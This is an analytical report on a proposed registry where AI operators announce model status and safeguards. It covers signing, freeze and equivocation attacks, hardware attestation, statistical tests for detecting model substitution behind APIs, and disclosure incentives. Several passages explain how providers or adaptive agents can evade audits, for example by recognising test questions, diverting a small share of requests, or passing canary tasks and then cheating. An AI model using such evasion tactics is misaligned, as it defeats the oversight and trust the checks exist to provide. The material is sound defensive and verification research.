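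The simplest way to share an entry is the agent card of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that lets agents from different companies work together. A card is a file on the agent's own web host that lists its skills, its address and the ways to log in. The owner changes the card by editing the file and can withdraw it by taking the file down, but this does not affect copies that others have saved. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) points out that the card has no lifetime field, so those copies don't expire by themselves. The filename to look for has also changed. Singh and colleagues give it as agent.json, while Jimenez's draft of May 2026 gives agent-card.json.

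The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data, has a central registry of servers that offer them. A publisher logs in through GitHub, proves control of its internet domain if it wants to use that name, and submits a versioned description. Applications and private mirrors then poll the registry and store the results, so a correction takes as long to spread as the slowest poll in the chain. Singh and colleagues describe no message that would make a mirror drop a withdrawn server before its next poll.

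AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service, which came out of Cisco, combines federated registries with a hash table. One part of the table maps a skill, such as translation, to the hashes of matching agent records. Another maps each hash to the registries that hold the record. Records never change, so an update requires a new record with a new hash. To remove an agent from the results, the publisher issues a new index that omits it. In the design Muscariello and colleagues describe, caches keep an old index until a newer one appears, rather than dropping it after a set time (hard state). A reader that can't get the new index may therefore still find the removed agent.

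*Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello and Polic, 2026), a draft that expires on 7 January 2027, keeps the unchanging records. The fields it lists for a record include a creation date but no expiry date. Leaving out an expiry date suits a finished test result but not the status of a safeguard, which can change.

### NANDA's two layers

The design of NANDA, a project led by MIT researchers, is closer to a model entry split into fast-changing and slow-changing parts. Raskar and colleagues propose a small index record that rarely changes and contains the agent's identifier, a lifetime, a signature and links to further information. A separate signed document called AgentFacts lists the agent's skills, addresses and certificates. AgentFacts has its own lifetime, and the agent's owner can update it without changing the index.

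Addresses get the shortest lifetimes: one to six hours for fixed ones, 5 to 15 minutes for rotating ones, and 30 to 60 seconds for temporary routing. Raskar and colleagues leave open who should set these values. Their AgentFacts example also includes the auditor's name and a "last audited" date, which is close to the evidence date that a model entry needs.

The index is designed as a "quilt" that can link to registries run by companies or governments instead of listing their agents itself. This makes joining easier, but it also lets a company decide which of its agents outsiders see. Raskar and colleagues accept that the index will have poorer information about agents in linked registries.

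They also promise "sub-second revocation", but this is a design target for which they report no measurements, and they leave the formal revocation procedure to future work. In the mechanism they outline, certificates last less than five minutes, and issuers publish lists of revoked certificates, which clients check when they deal with an agent.

A client that checks the list before every request could learn of a revocation within a second. A client that can't reach the list might rely on a revoked certificate until it expires, which could take almost five minutes. A client that relies only on a stored index record could take longer to learn of the revocation, since the example record has a lifetime of an hour. The certification in the example AgentFacts lasts a year.

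The limit of 120 bytes per index record that Raskar and colleagues set is also a target. In their example, the identifier, name and three web addresses take up more than 230 characters before the signature. A more compact encoding might fit, but the example doesn't use one.

Muscariello and colleagues similarly report no tests in their discussion of AGNTCY's performance. They divide the delay of a search into five parts and explain how caching would shorten some of them, but give no timings. The evidence for the Xerox work is stronger. Demers and colleagues installed on the company's real network a version of anti-entropy that favours nearby servers, and report a significant improvement in performance.

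It is harder to establish how much anyone uses these newer systems in late 2026. The evidence is strongest for MCP and A2A, because designers of other directories expect to encounter them. Jimenez and Pioli include both among the protocols an agent can declare, and Muscariello and Polic convert AGNTCY's records into both formats. AGNTCY has public code and a reference implementation. NANDA has a prototype, and Singh and colleagues mention that people have explored its design in companies. These are signs of interest and engineering work, but they don't include the number of live entries, the number of searches, or how long a withdrawal takes to reach the last copy.

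## Whether an announcement is authentic, the same for everyone, and true

Suppose D receives version 8 of operator A's entry through a relay, and the entry lists a classifier. D can rely on the entry only if A wrote it, A hasn't replaced it since, A told everyone else the same thing, and the classifier is actually on. Each condition can hold while the next one fails. An entry that A wrote may be out of date. If it is A's newest, A may still have told C something different. Even if A told every operator the same thing, it may be false.

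### Signatures and replayed messages

To check A's signature, D has to know which public key belongs to A. If operators' names are their domain names, each operator can publish its key on its own website. Someone who breaks into the website could swap the key, so receivers should save the old key and treat an unexplained change as a warning.

A signature covers the exact characters of an entry, so if a relay stores the entry in a database and later writes out the fields in a different order, the signature check fails even though the content is the same. Pioli's agent-directory draft deals with this by requiring a fixed field order, spacing and number format.

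A recorded message keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could resend an old registration to put an agent back on the list. Pioli's draft prevents this with a nonce, a number meant to be used once. Before an agent registers or refreshes its entry, it fetches a nonce from the directory and signs it along with the registration and the current time. The directory accepts each nonce only once or within a narrow period, with a recommended lifetime of five minutes.

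This protects the directory more than its readers. Lookups in the draft carry no such proof, so a reader has to trust the directory's answer or, if it came from another directory, that directory's signature. A registry shared by rivals should instead give every reader the author's signature along with the entry.

Nonces also don't suit announcements, because A would need a separate one from each of the 49 other operators every time. The sequence number gives most of the same protection, since a receiver that has number 40 ignores a replay of number 39. But D could still use a nonce before doing something risky, by sending A a new random number and asking for the current status. A signs its reply together with that number, so it can't have signed the reply before D asked, whatever anybody's clock shows.

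### Old statements that are still valid

Sequence numbers don't help if D never sees the newer entries. Suppose D gets all its entries through C, and A withdraws its classifier and announces this in entry 41. C can carry out a freeze attack by continuing to give D entry 40, which has A's signature and hasn't expired.

The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, lists it among the attacks that an update system must withstand. Work on the framework began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular package managers for Linux. It divides the signing among four roles:

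- The root role states which keys the other roles use. Its own keys should stay offline.
- The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of the software files.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of all the targets lists.
- The timestamp role regularly signs a short-lived statement that contains the hash of the newest snapshot.

A computer looking for updates fetches the timestamp first. If a malicious mirror keeps serving an old timestamp, that timestamp soon expires and the computer detects the problem. The framework can't stop the mirror from withholding the update, because whoever controls a connection can always block it.

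In a registry, the status part of an entry already works like a timestamp. C can freeze it for at most 65 minutes before D sees that the entry has expired. But the assessment part lasts 6.5 days and the background part 195 days, so C could pass on every new status while withholding a changed risk classification for most of a week. C could also give D an old assessment with a new background part, a combination that A never published.

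The Update Framework uses its snapshot to prevent such combinations, and A can do the same by including the hashes of its current assessment and background parts in every status announcement. D then learns within 65 minutes that its assessment is out of date, even if C refuses to supply the new one. The two hashes add only 64 bytes to each message.

The key for such frequent signing has to be on an internet-connected server, where it is easier to steal. The framework's timestamp key is of little use to a thief, because it signs only the hash of a snapshot. A's status key is more useful to a thief, because it signs whether a model is suspended and which safeguard settings apply. A could let the server's key repeat the current status or announce a suspension, but require a second, offline key to lift a suspension or change the safeguard settings. A thief with only the server's key could then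 make A's models look suspended, which would be a nuisance, but couldn't make a suspended model look safe to use.

The thief might also send an announcement numbered one billion, which would make A's real announcement number 42 look old. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. Receivers can recover if they restart the count when A replaces the stolen key.

### Two texts under one number

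Equivocation is harder to notice. A signs one version 8 for B that lists the classifier as on, and another for C that lists it as off. Both signatures are valid, and neither text is older.

The rule for merging copies hides the problem. B and C both have number 8, so software that compares only the numbers treats their copies as identical. The software also has to compare the hashes. If the numbers match but the hashes differ, the two signed texts prove that A's key signed both, and B can show them to anybody.

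If 50 operators also pull entries from each other, they would usually discover conflicting texts quickly. If A gives a false text to D alone, D will almost certainly find the conflict the first time it pulls from another operator. But if D gets everything through C, and C cooperates with A, D has no independent copy to compare.

Website certificates once had a similar weakness. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and obtained a false certificate for Google's sites. Google had no public list to check for it. In response, engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which issuers record the certificates they issue. Major browsers now reject certificates without evidence of logging, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

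These logs are append-only, which outsiders can check with a tree of hashes. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. It signs the root and the number of entries. To prove that an entry is in the log, it supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and the reader recalculates the root from the entry and those hashes. A similar proof shows that a newer root still includes all the earlier entries in the same order, so nobody can delete or rewrite one unnoticed.

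The proofs are small. If 40 deployments each announced their status every ten minutes, a log of the announcements would gain about 2.1 million entries a year. A proof for one of those entries would need about 22 hashes, or 700 bytes.

But the organisation that runs the log can equivocate too, by showing B a log with one version 8 and C a log with the other. Each log would be append-only and pass every check. B and C can discover this only by comparing the signed roots they received, or by asking somebody else to. With a log, they have to compare one root instead of thousands of entries.

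An honest operator can equivocate by accident. Suppose A issues versions 7 and 8, then its database fails and it restores a backup made before either of them. Its server then reuses the numbers 7 and 8 for new texts. Operators that received the original version 8 keep it, while D, which was offline when the original was sent, stores the new one. The two signed texts look the same as they would if A had meant to deceive.

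So receivers shouldn't treat a single conflict as proof of a lie. They can keep both texts, act on the more cautious one, and wait for A to issue a higher number with an explanation. After restoring a backup, A can avoid the accident by first getting the highest number under its name from several operators or a log, then continuing from there.

### Findings by others, and attestation by hardware

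The measures described so far work just as well for a false entry. One remedy is to have somebody other than A sign statements about A's model. Raskar and colleagues propose this for AI agents. A company, a consortium or a certification body would sign each claim about what an agent can do, and such bodies could vouch for one another. Readers would need to contact the issuer only to check whether a claim had been revoked. In a registry of models, A couldn't edit or delete an evaluator's finding, because the evaluator would be the author of that entry.

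The signature shows who made the finding. The finding's value depends on the evaluator, the test, and whether the evaluator signs only what it saw. An evaluator that tests a closed model through its API sees text, not weights or classifier settings, so any hash in its finding usually comes from the operator. A careful finding might state that the service at a certain address blocked 94 of 100 attacks on 3 September, and that according to A it was running safeguard settings b7d0…33c8. If A gave the evaluator a stricter classifier than its customers get, even this accurate finding would mislead readers.

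Hardware attestation can close part of that gap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where the machine's operator can't secretly change the software. The chip hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The customer also supplies a nonce for the chip to sign, so the operator can't replay an old answer. If the signed hash matches the one from the evaluator's test, the customer is using the same software and weights.

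Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, total output fell by 2.9%, though users waited 16% longer for the first word. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. These slowdowns are small, but frontier models run on many chips, which this test didn't cover.

With attestation, the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator. It works only if operators offer it and somebody publishes the hashes to compare against. It also covers only the server that answers. A could run a few attested servers for customers who ask and ordinary ones for everybody else, so each customer has to check its own connection. The classifier also has to run inside the protected area, or the signed hash won't cover it.

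### Testing which model is behind an API

Customers can also test a service without the operator's help. The usual worry is that the operator advertises one model but secretly serves a cheaper one, or a copy whose weights have been rounded to save memory.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The auditor runs the published weights on its own computers and sends the same prompts to the API. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). Call this count the similarity. The test statistic is

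distance = (average similarity within the API's answers) + (average similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

If both groups come from the same model, the three averages differ only by chance, so the distance is close to zero. The auditor repeatedly compares reference samples with each other to learn how large a distance chance can produce, then sets the threshold so that an API serving the reference model fails only 5% of the time.

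With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration, such as rounding or a hidden watermark, about three times in four. It detected the mildest rounding, from 32 bits per number to 16, much less often. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. Some services' answers differed from those of Meta's weights as much as a different model's would have.

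A provider that expects an audit can make a substituted model harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that when only a fifth of the answers came from a rounded copy, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. The provider might also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking a model for its name is even less reliable, because a hidden instruction can tell it to give a different one.

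Later researchers worked on catching providers that divert only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of questions needed. If the provider diverts a share ε of requests and each diverted answer gives itself away with probability q, the chance that m questions all miss is about e^(−mεq). To keep this chance below δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

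If the provider diverts 10% of requests and a fifth of the diverted answers are detectable, an auditor who accepts a 5% chance of missing the diversion needs to ask about 150 questions. The detectable share, q, is hard to predict. For rounded copies, it depended on both the questions and the model, with no general rule.

Honest providers also use different settings for randomness, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own hidden instructions, so a test can wrongly flag them as cheating. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell these differences from cheating, based on the idea that an honest provider's settings shift all its answers a little, while diverted requests produce a few very strange ones.

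For each token of an answer, they calculate how surprising it is to the claimed model (s), how surprising a token in that place should be on average (H), and the variance of that surprise (σ²). The answer's score is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

They then choose the randomness setting that brings the scores closest to zero overall, which removes the general shift, and count the answers that still score above 3. The provider fails if the count is higher than any of 16 to 19 honest configurations would normally produce. For one model with short answers, the limit was 7 out of 200.

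The test raised few false alarms on 26 services that the researchers classed as honest. When a provider diverted 10% of requests to a substitute, the test detected this with 200 questions at least 69% of the time for 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. It performed worst when the substitute was an older release of the claimed model, served by the model's own developer. With long answers, the test almost never detected that substitute, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests.

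The researchers work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and compared their own test with adapted versions of competing tests. One of these, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks each API answer among many answers generated locally. If the API and local models are the same, every rank is equally likely. In the comparison, both this test and Model Equality Testing missed every provider that diverted 10% of requests.

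In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that asks a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed this check. To learn how reliable such results are, they built three endpoints that served the advertised model and three that did not, then tested all six with both LLMmap and Model Equality Testing.

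| Test | Tried on | Honest services flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues | Altered models, all answers affected | 5%, by design | 23% (median) |
| Model Equality Testing, by Zhang and colleagues | Three complete substitutions | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| LLMmap, by Zhang and colleagues | The same three | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing, by Mei and colleagues | 10% of requests diverted, short answers | 0.5% at most | Practically all |
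| API-TAIL, by Mei and colleagues | 10% of requests diverted | 6.9% at most | 1% (median); practically all in the worst case |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the tasks differ. A test's error rate on complete substitution is almost useless for predicting whether it would catch a provider that diverts one request in ten.

Small error rates also add up over repeated audits. An honest service with a 6.9% false-alarm rate would fail between three and four weekly audits a year on average. But repetition also makes cheating easier to catch: if one audit has a 33% chance of detecting it, five independent audits have an 86% chance.

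API-TAIL needs the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it on Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. They can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API, as Zhang and colleagues did. But for the developer's own service, their only reference is its earlier answers, which may reveal that something changed but not whether the model was originally the advertised one. Many stronger checks need access that hosted services don't give, so *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for evidence in the reasoning summaries that some hosted models provide.

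Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer would be more reliable, but they need the provider's cooperation and a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) aims to make proofs practical for language models while keeping the weights secret.

### The right model with the wrong safeguards

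Even with a perfect test of identity, D couldn't tell whether A's classifier is on. A test of the weights would give the same result for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, despite their different safeguards.

Ordinary test questions rarely reveal whether an API is running a classifier for dangerous requests. In most of their tests, Gao and colleagues asked the model to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia. That request shouldn't trigger the classifier, so the API would give the same answers with it on or off.

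Zhang and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show that a resold model can pass an identity test and still behave very differently from the official one. LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers. Model Equality Testing detected no difference on a set of mathematics problems, but on two sets of harmful requests it detected that every reseller's answers differed from Google's. Under one type of attack, the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67. The resold versions also answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official API.

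Nobody outside the resellers knows the reason. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the resellers may have served the right model but changed something around it. Either way, someone who measured safety through a reseller would have thought Google's model safer than it was.

To test a safeguard, an evaluator has to attack it. One blocked attack shows only that something blocked that request. If 100 attacks drawn at random from a larger collection all fail, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the collection would succeed. This estimate doesn't cover attacks outside the collection, which are the ones real attackers look for. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 came from expert work rather than from sampling a list.

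A test can also be sensitive to the wrong things. One service openly adds its own hidden instructions, which could have been a safeguard, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### A simulated network of agents

Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks*, put several of these checks together in a design for AI agents that find and hire each other. Each agent publishes a signed description of its abilities as soft state. How thoroughly others check an agent depends on the risk of the task:

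- For low-risk tasks, such as finding public information, they rely on its reputation.
- For medium-risk tasks, they first give it a small test task with a known answer, called a canary, and move on to another agent if it fails.
- For high-risk tasks, such as making a booking, they require evidence, including signed records of the tools it used and hardware attestation.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this design in a simulation of 20 to 200 agents. In each 60-second run, simulated users wanted one agent to make a poster and another to publish it. The simulation included index poisoning, in which an attacker creates many false identities and signs exaggerated descriptions for all of them so that they come first in search results. These descriptions are authentic and up to date, but false. The simulation also included capability drift, in which an agent stays online but can no longer do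 what it advertised, for example because its battery is low. A user who relied on such an outdated description failed 60% of the time.

When users chose the top result, the success rate fell quickly as the share of false identities rose towards half. With canary tests and a second choice, the success rate stayed much higher. Wang and colleagues plot these rates as curves but don't state the values.

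Wang and colleagues report that the time to find an agent hardly changed as the network grew, and that most message traffic came from refreshing descriptions. In their settings, agents refresh a description after about 80% of its lifetime, so 100 agents with a 15-second lifetime send about eight refreshes a second. With a 5-second lifetime, they would send 25 a second. Longer lifetimes led to more failures under drift, and the researchers consider about 15 seconds the best compromise.

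That figure doesn't apply to a registry of models, whose safeguards change over weeks or months, not seconds. The published settings also include slow messages but no lost ones. If a description is refreshed at 80% of its lifetime, one lost message is enough to make it expire by mistake.

More important, the false agents in the simulation don't adapt. A real attacker could do the canary task properly and cheat on the job that follows, just as a dishonest provider can recognise test questions. The simulation ran no language models, and it reduced the match between a request and an agent's abilities to a single number. It shows that canaries help if they catch bad agents, but not how often they would catch them. It seems plausible that they would for poster design, because a user can see whether a test picture is any good, but the answer to a harmless canary doesn't reveal a missing safeguard.

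### What an outsider can verify

The table assumes that the outsider has A's public key and can reach several other operators, but has no access to A's computers.

| Claim | Method | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| A sent the entry | Digital signature | Yes, unless somebody stole A's key |
| It is A's newest entry | Nonce in a direct question to A | Yes, at the moment A replies |
| It is A's newest entry, received through a relay | Sequence number and signed expiry time | Only to within the lifetime, 65 minutes for the status part |
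| Everyone received the same entry | Comparing hashes, or the signed roots of a log | Yes, among those who compare; not during a partition |
| A service runs the open-weight model it names | Statistical tests | Partly; tests may miss a similar model or a small share of diverted requests |
| A reseller passes on the closed model it names | Comparison with the developer's API | Partly, for the same reasons |
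| A developer's own service runs the closed model it names | Hardware attestation | Unverifiable unless the developer offers attestation and someone trusted has published the hash |
| A classifier is on | Test attacks; hardware attestation | Partly; for the requests sent or the server attested |
| The safeguards withstand known attacks | An independent evaluator's signed findings | Partly; for the version and date of the test |
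| The safeguards withstand new attacks | None | Unverifiable |
| A rechecked its evidence on the date it gives | None, unless an evaluator did the check | Unverifiable |
| A describes its internal deployments correctly | None without access to A's systems | Unverifiable |

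## Why operators would report, and who may see the entries

Only the operator itself knows which models its staff use, and as of late 2026 no law requires it to tell other operators. A shared registry therefore depends on operators choosing to report, even though others get most of the benefit from each operator's entries.

As an invented example, suppose 50 operators could join a registry, and keeping entries costs each of them $100,000 a year in staff time, legal advice and lost secrecy. Each operator's entries are worth $10,000 a year to each of the other 49, and $20,000 to the operator itself because customers trust it more. If all 50 report, each gains 490,000 + 20,000 − 100,000 = $410,000 a year. An operator that only reads the other 49's entries gains $490,000, so each does better by not reporting. If they all act on this, the registry stays empty.

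Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a rule of reciprocity for sharing safety information among developers: only those that contribute receive what the others contribute. Under this rule, A would gain a net $410,000 by joining and nothing by staying out. However, the rule can withhold only entries that aren't public, so a registry that publishes more has less to offer its members. If the public part of the registry already gives A $430,000 of the $490,000, joining adds $60,000 plus $20,000 in trust, less than the $100,000 it costs.

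### The gains and the risks for one operator

The most direct benefit to operators is a warning from a rival that has already met the problem. Reporting can also build customers' trust, which has mattered more since June, when, as De Mooy points out, universities, hospitals and banks found out that a government decision could switch off a supplier they depended on. Customers can plan more easily if a supplier reports suspensions promptly.

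Operators may also hope to avoid stricter law. In November 2026, California's governor proposed that the state set baseline safety standards, widen incident reporting and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In the same week, Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her federal FRONTIER Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). If voluntary reporting did hold off such laws, operators that never reported would benefit equally, so the hope of avoiding them gives any one operator little reason to join.

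Kolt and colleagues list four risks for developers: rivals may exploit commercial secrets, admitting problems may damage a developer's reputation, a report may become evidence in a lawsuit, and a developer may expose itself while its competitors stay quiet. They add that a legal duty to disclose test results might lead some developers to test less thoroughly. A registry adds the risk that attackers will read it and learn when to strike, for example from an entry recording that A withdrew a classifier at 10:00.

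Involving regulators could also discourage operators from reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The Forum represents those companies, so one would expect it to argue this, but the shutdown of Fable 5 in June, after a report of a jailbreak, supports the warning.

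Governments could offer legal protection in return for reporting. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who submit to certification by government-approved private bodies be shielded from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. That is a lot to give in exchange for registry entries, and a limited-use rule would concede less. Regulators couldn't use a prompt and accurate report as evidence against the operator that filed it, but could still act on evidence they found elsewhere. Australia's plan for mandatory incident reports, announced on 10 November 2026, contains no such rule, although a government review published that day recommends exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)).

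A could also join and report falsely. If falsely reporting "classifier on" saves A $1 million in sales, and outsiders discover one such lie in five, getting caught has to cost A more than $5 million to make lying unprofitable. Kolt and colleagues suggest a kind of bond, which developers pay on joining and get back in stages if they participate in good faith. No realistic bond is large enough to deter false claims that outsiders can't check, such as those about internal deployments, because the chance of discovery is close to zero.

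### When silence counts as bad news

Two economists concluded in 1981 that, under certain conditions, firms will reveal even unflattering facts when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman made the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose ten operators have tested their safeguards and scored 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each can prove its score or say nothing. If all stay silent, customers assume the average, 55, so the operators with 60 or more do better by disclosing. The remaining five average 30, so those with 40 and 50 disclose. The remaining three average 20, so the operator with 30 discloses, followed by the one with 20. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only the operator that scored 10 still silent, so customers can infer its score.

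The argument assumes that customers can verify claims, that disclosure costs almost nothing, that everyone knows the firm has the information, and that customers treat silence as bad news. These conditions hold unevenly across frontier operators.

Customers can check whether a model is available and, in part, whether a classifier is on, but they can't check internal deployments. Grossman's version of the argument doesn't require customers to verify claims immediately, because the risk of being caught and penalized later also deters lying. For internal deployments, it is doubtful that a lie would be discovered and penalized even later.

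Sending an entry costs almost nothing, but it may reveal valuable secrets. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that such a loss stops the unravelling partway, so that those with the worst information stay silent. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, disclosing loses an operator the equivalent of c points, and everyone below some score t stays silent. Customers then credit a silent operator with t/2, the average score of the silent group. An operator exactly at t gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when t = 2c. A loss of 10 points therefore keeps the worst fifth silent, and a loss of 50 points keeps everyone silent.

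**Everyone knows the firm has the information.** Everyone knows that OpenAI knows whether GPT-6 Astra is running. Nobody outside knows whether a small cloud company has ever tested the open model it hosts. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that firms with bad results can hide among firms with none. If a share q of operators have no result and disclosure is free, the operator at the borderline t compares its own score with the average for silent operators, some of whom are merely uninformed. Setting the two equal gives

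t = 100 × √q / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of operators have no result, operators that score below 33 stay silent. If only one in a hundred has no result, those that score below 9 still stay silent, so a few operators with nothing to report allow quite a lot of others to hide bad results.

**Customers may not be suspicious enough when operators withhold information.** In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had one player decide whether to reveal a number to another, who then guessed it. Players with low numbers often withheld them, and the guessers didn't suspect strongly enough that a withheld number was low. The guessers improved when they learned the true number after each round, but customers of AI models seldom get that kind of feedback.

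What counts as bad news is also unclear. A high score for finding software flaws attracts security firms, but it may also prompt an export-control letter. An operator might therefore hide its best result rather than its worst, and readers couldn't tell which it had hidden.

### What a schedule adds

Without a registry, nobody notices that A has said nothing this week. With announcements every ten minutes, every other operator notices within about an hour. In Dye's terms, the schedule reduces the share of silences with an innocent explanation, and that share falls as the silence lengthens. A broken server could easily explain an afternoon's silence, but it can't plausibly explain three weeks of it.

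The schedule doesn't help if A keeps announcing an entry with an empty field. A registry could therefore allow only three values in a capability field: a result, "not tested" or "withheld". An operator that has a bad result and signs "not tested" is lying, and an auditor or a former employee can expose the lie. One that writes "withheld" admits that it has a result, and readers can draw their own conclusions. The rule stops operators from hiding bad results in the way Dye describes, as long as they fear being caught in a signed lie more than they fear a bad score.

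A government may also forbid an operator to reveal an order. Some internet companies have dealt with this by publishing "warrant canaries", regular statements that they have received no secret order, and stopping if one arrives. A suspended operator under such a ban could let its status expire instead of signing a false one. Whether a court would accept this is uncertain.

Because the schedule makes silence so visible, an operator that joins and then stops reporting stands out more than one of the many that never joined. An operator that expects bad news next year therefore has a reason not to join now. The schedule puts pressure on members to keep reporting, but the decision to join still depends on gains such as reciprocity.

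### Six contributors out of about 190

Companies have faced the same choice about reporting cyberattacks. From the late 1990s, American industries such as banking and electricity set up information sharing and analysis centres so that companies could warn each other about attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled such arrangements in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, sharing could give firms the same security for less money, but each firm did better by using the others' information and withholding its own, unless it was rewarded for contributing.

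The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed many of the legal risks. It protected companies from lawsuits over the technical warning signs they shared under its rules, gave them an antitrust exemption, and exempted what they told the government from disclosure under freedom-of-information law. The Department of Homeland Security ran an automated system for passing the warnings on. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving data from this system, but only six were contributing any.

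The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of warning signs shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency stopped contributing. Many companies also exchanged warnings through their industry's centre or a security firm, so the figures understate how much they shared overall. Still, legal protection wasn't enough to make companies contribute to the system when they could receive its data anyway.

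Members who don't contribute are easier to spot in a registry of models than in these systems. When a bank reports no attacks, nobody can tell whether it is hiding them or hasn't had any. But when an AI company sells a model to the public and has no entry for it, the other members can see that it isn't contributing and apply the reciprocity rule without an investigation. This doesn't work for models that the company only uses internally.

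### Competition law

Rivals that tell each other their plans may be breaking competition law. Ball argues that AI companies need an intermediary, either a government or a private governance body, to share safety information without that risk. The Frontier Model Forum already serves as an intermediary for its members, but it spent about a year working with their experts and lawyers to define what they could exchange, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

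The US antitrust agencies once had guidance for health care that firms in other industries also followed. It normally treated an exchange of price or cost data as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five firms. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023. A status entry is minutes old and names one company, so it would have failed the last two conditions, though it contains no prices.

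Publishing the status to everybody probably reduces the antitrust risk, because customers then learn as much as competitors do. Entries should not include release dates, prices or plans for future suspensions. A joint decision to suspend models is much riskier than an exchange of facts, since it could look like an agreement to restrict supply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety standards. Operators shouldn't plan on getting a waiver, because Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that they could be seen as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

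### Three levels of access

Much of the conflict between usefulness and secrecy disappears if different readers see different fields.

| Level | Fields | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Operator, model, access group, suspension and who ordered it, risk classification, dates of evidence and expiry | None; customers can observe much of this already |
| Participating operators and approved evaluators | What each safeguard covers, recent changes to it, test methods, kinds of attack that have succeeded | Would help attackers and casual copiers |
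| Governments | Working attacks, detailed results on weapons, protection of the weights, unreleased models in internal use | Could do serious damage if it leaked |

Kolt and colleagues divide the information differently. They would give descriptions of risks, incidents and safeguards to governments, independent experts and contributing developers. Only governments would receive information about development and deployment, including the areas in which a model is currently used. Kolt and colleagues group deployment with training methods and computing resources, which are trade secrets. Whether a public model is switched on isn't a secret, so a registry can safely make that fact public. They admit that the categories overlap.

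Another proposal is to remove the developer's name from damaging reports before other developers see them. This wouldn't work for status entries, which are useless without a name. Operators could report near misses anonymously, in a section separate from the status entries, but there are so few companies at the frontier that readers will often guess who wrote a report.

When a developer redacts a report under the state laws, other operators see the same redacted version as the public. Graded access would let them see some of the redacted text. The developer also chooses what to redact from each report. A registry's members would instead agree in advance which fields belong to which access level, so a company couldn't move a field to a more restricted level to hide bad news.

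The public entry can include a hash of each restricted field, which lets a government and a rival check that A showed them both the same text. But if a field can only be "on" or "off", anybody can hash both words and see which one matches. A should therefore add a long random number to the field before hashing it, and give that number only to readers allowed to see the field. A should also use a new random number for every announcement. If A reused the number, the hash would change only when the safeguard did, and an attacker could see when that happened.

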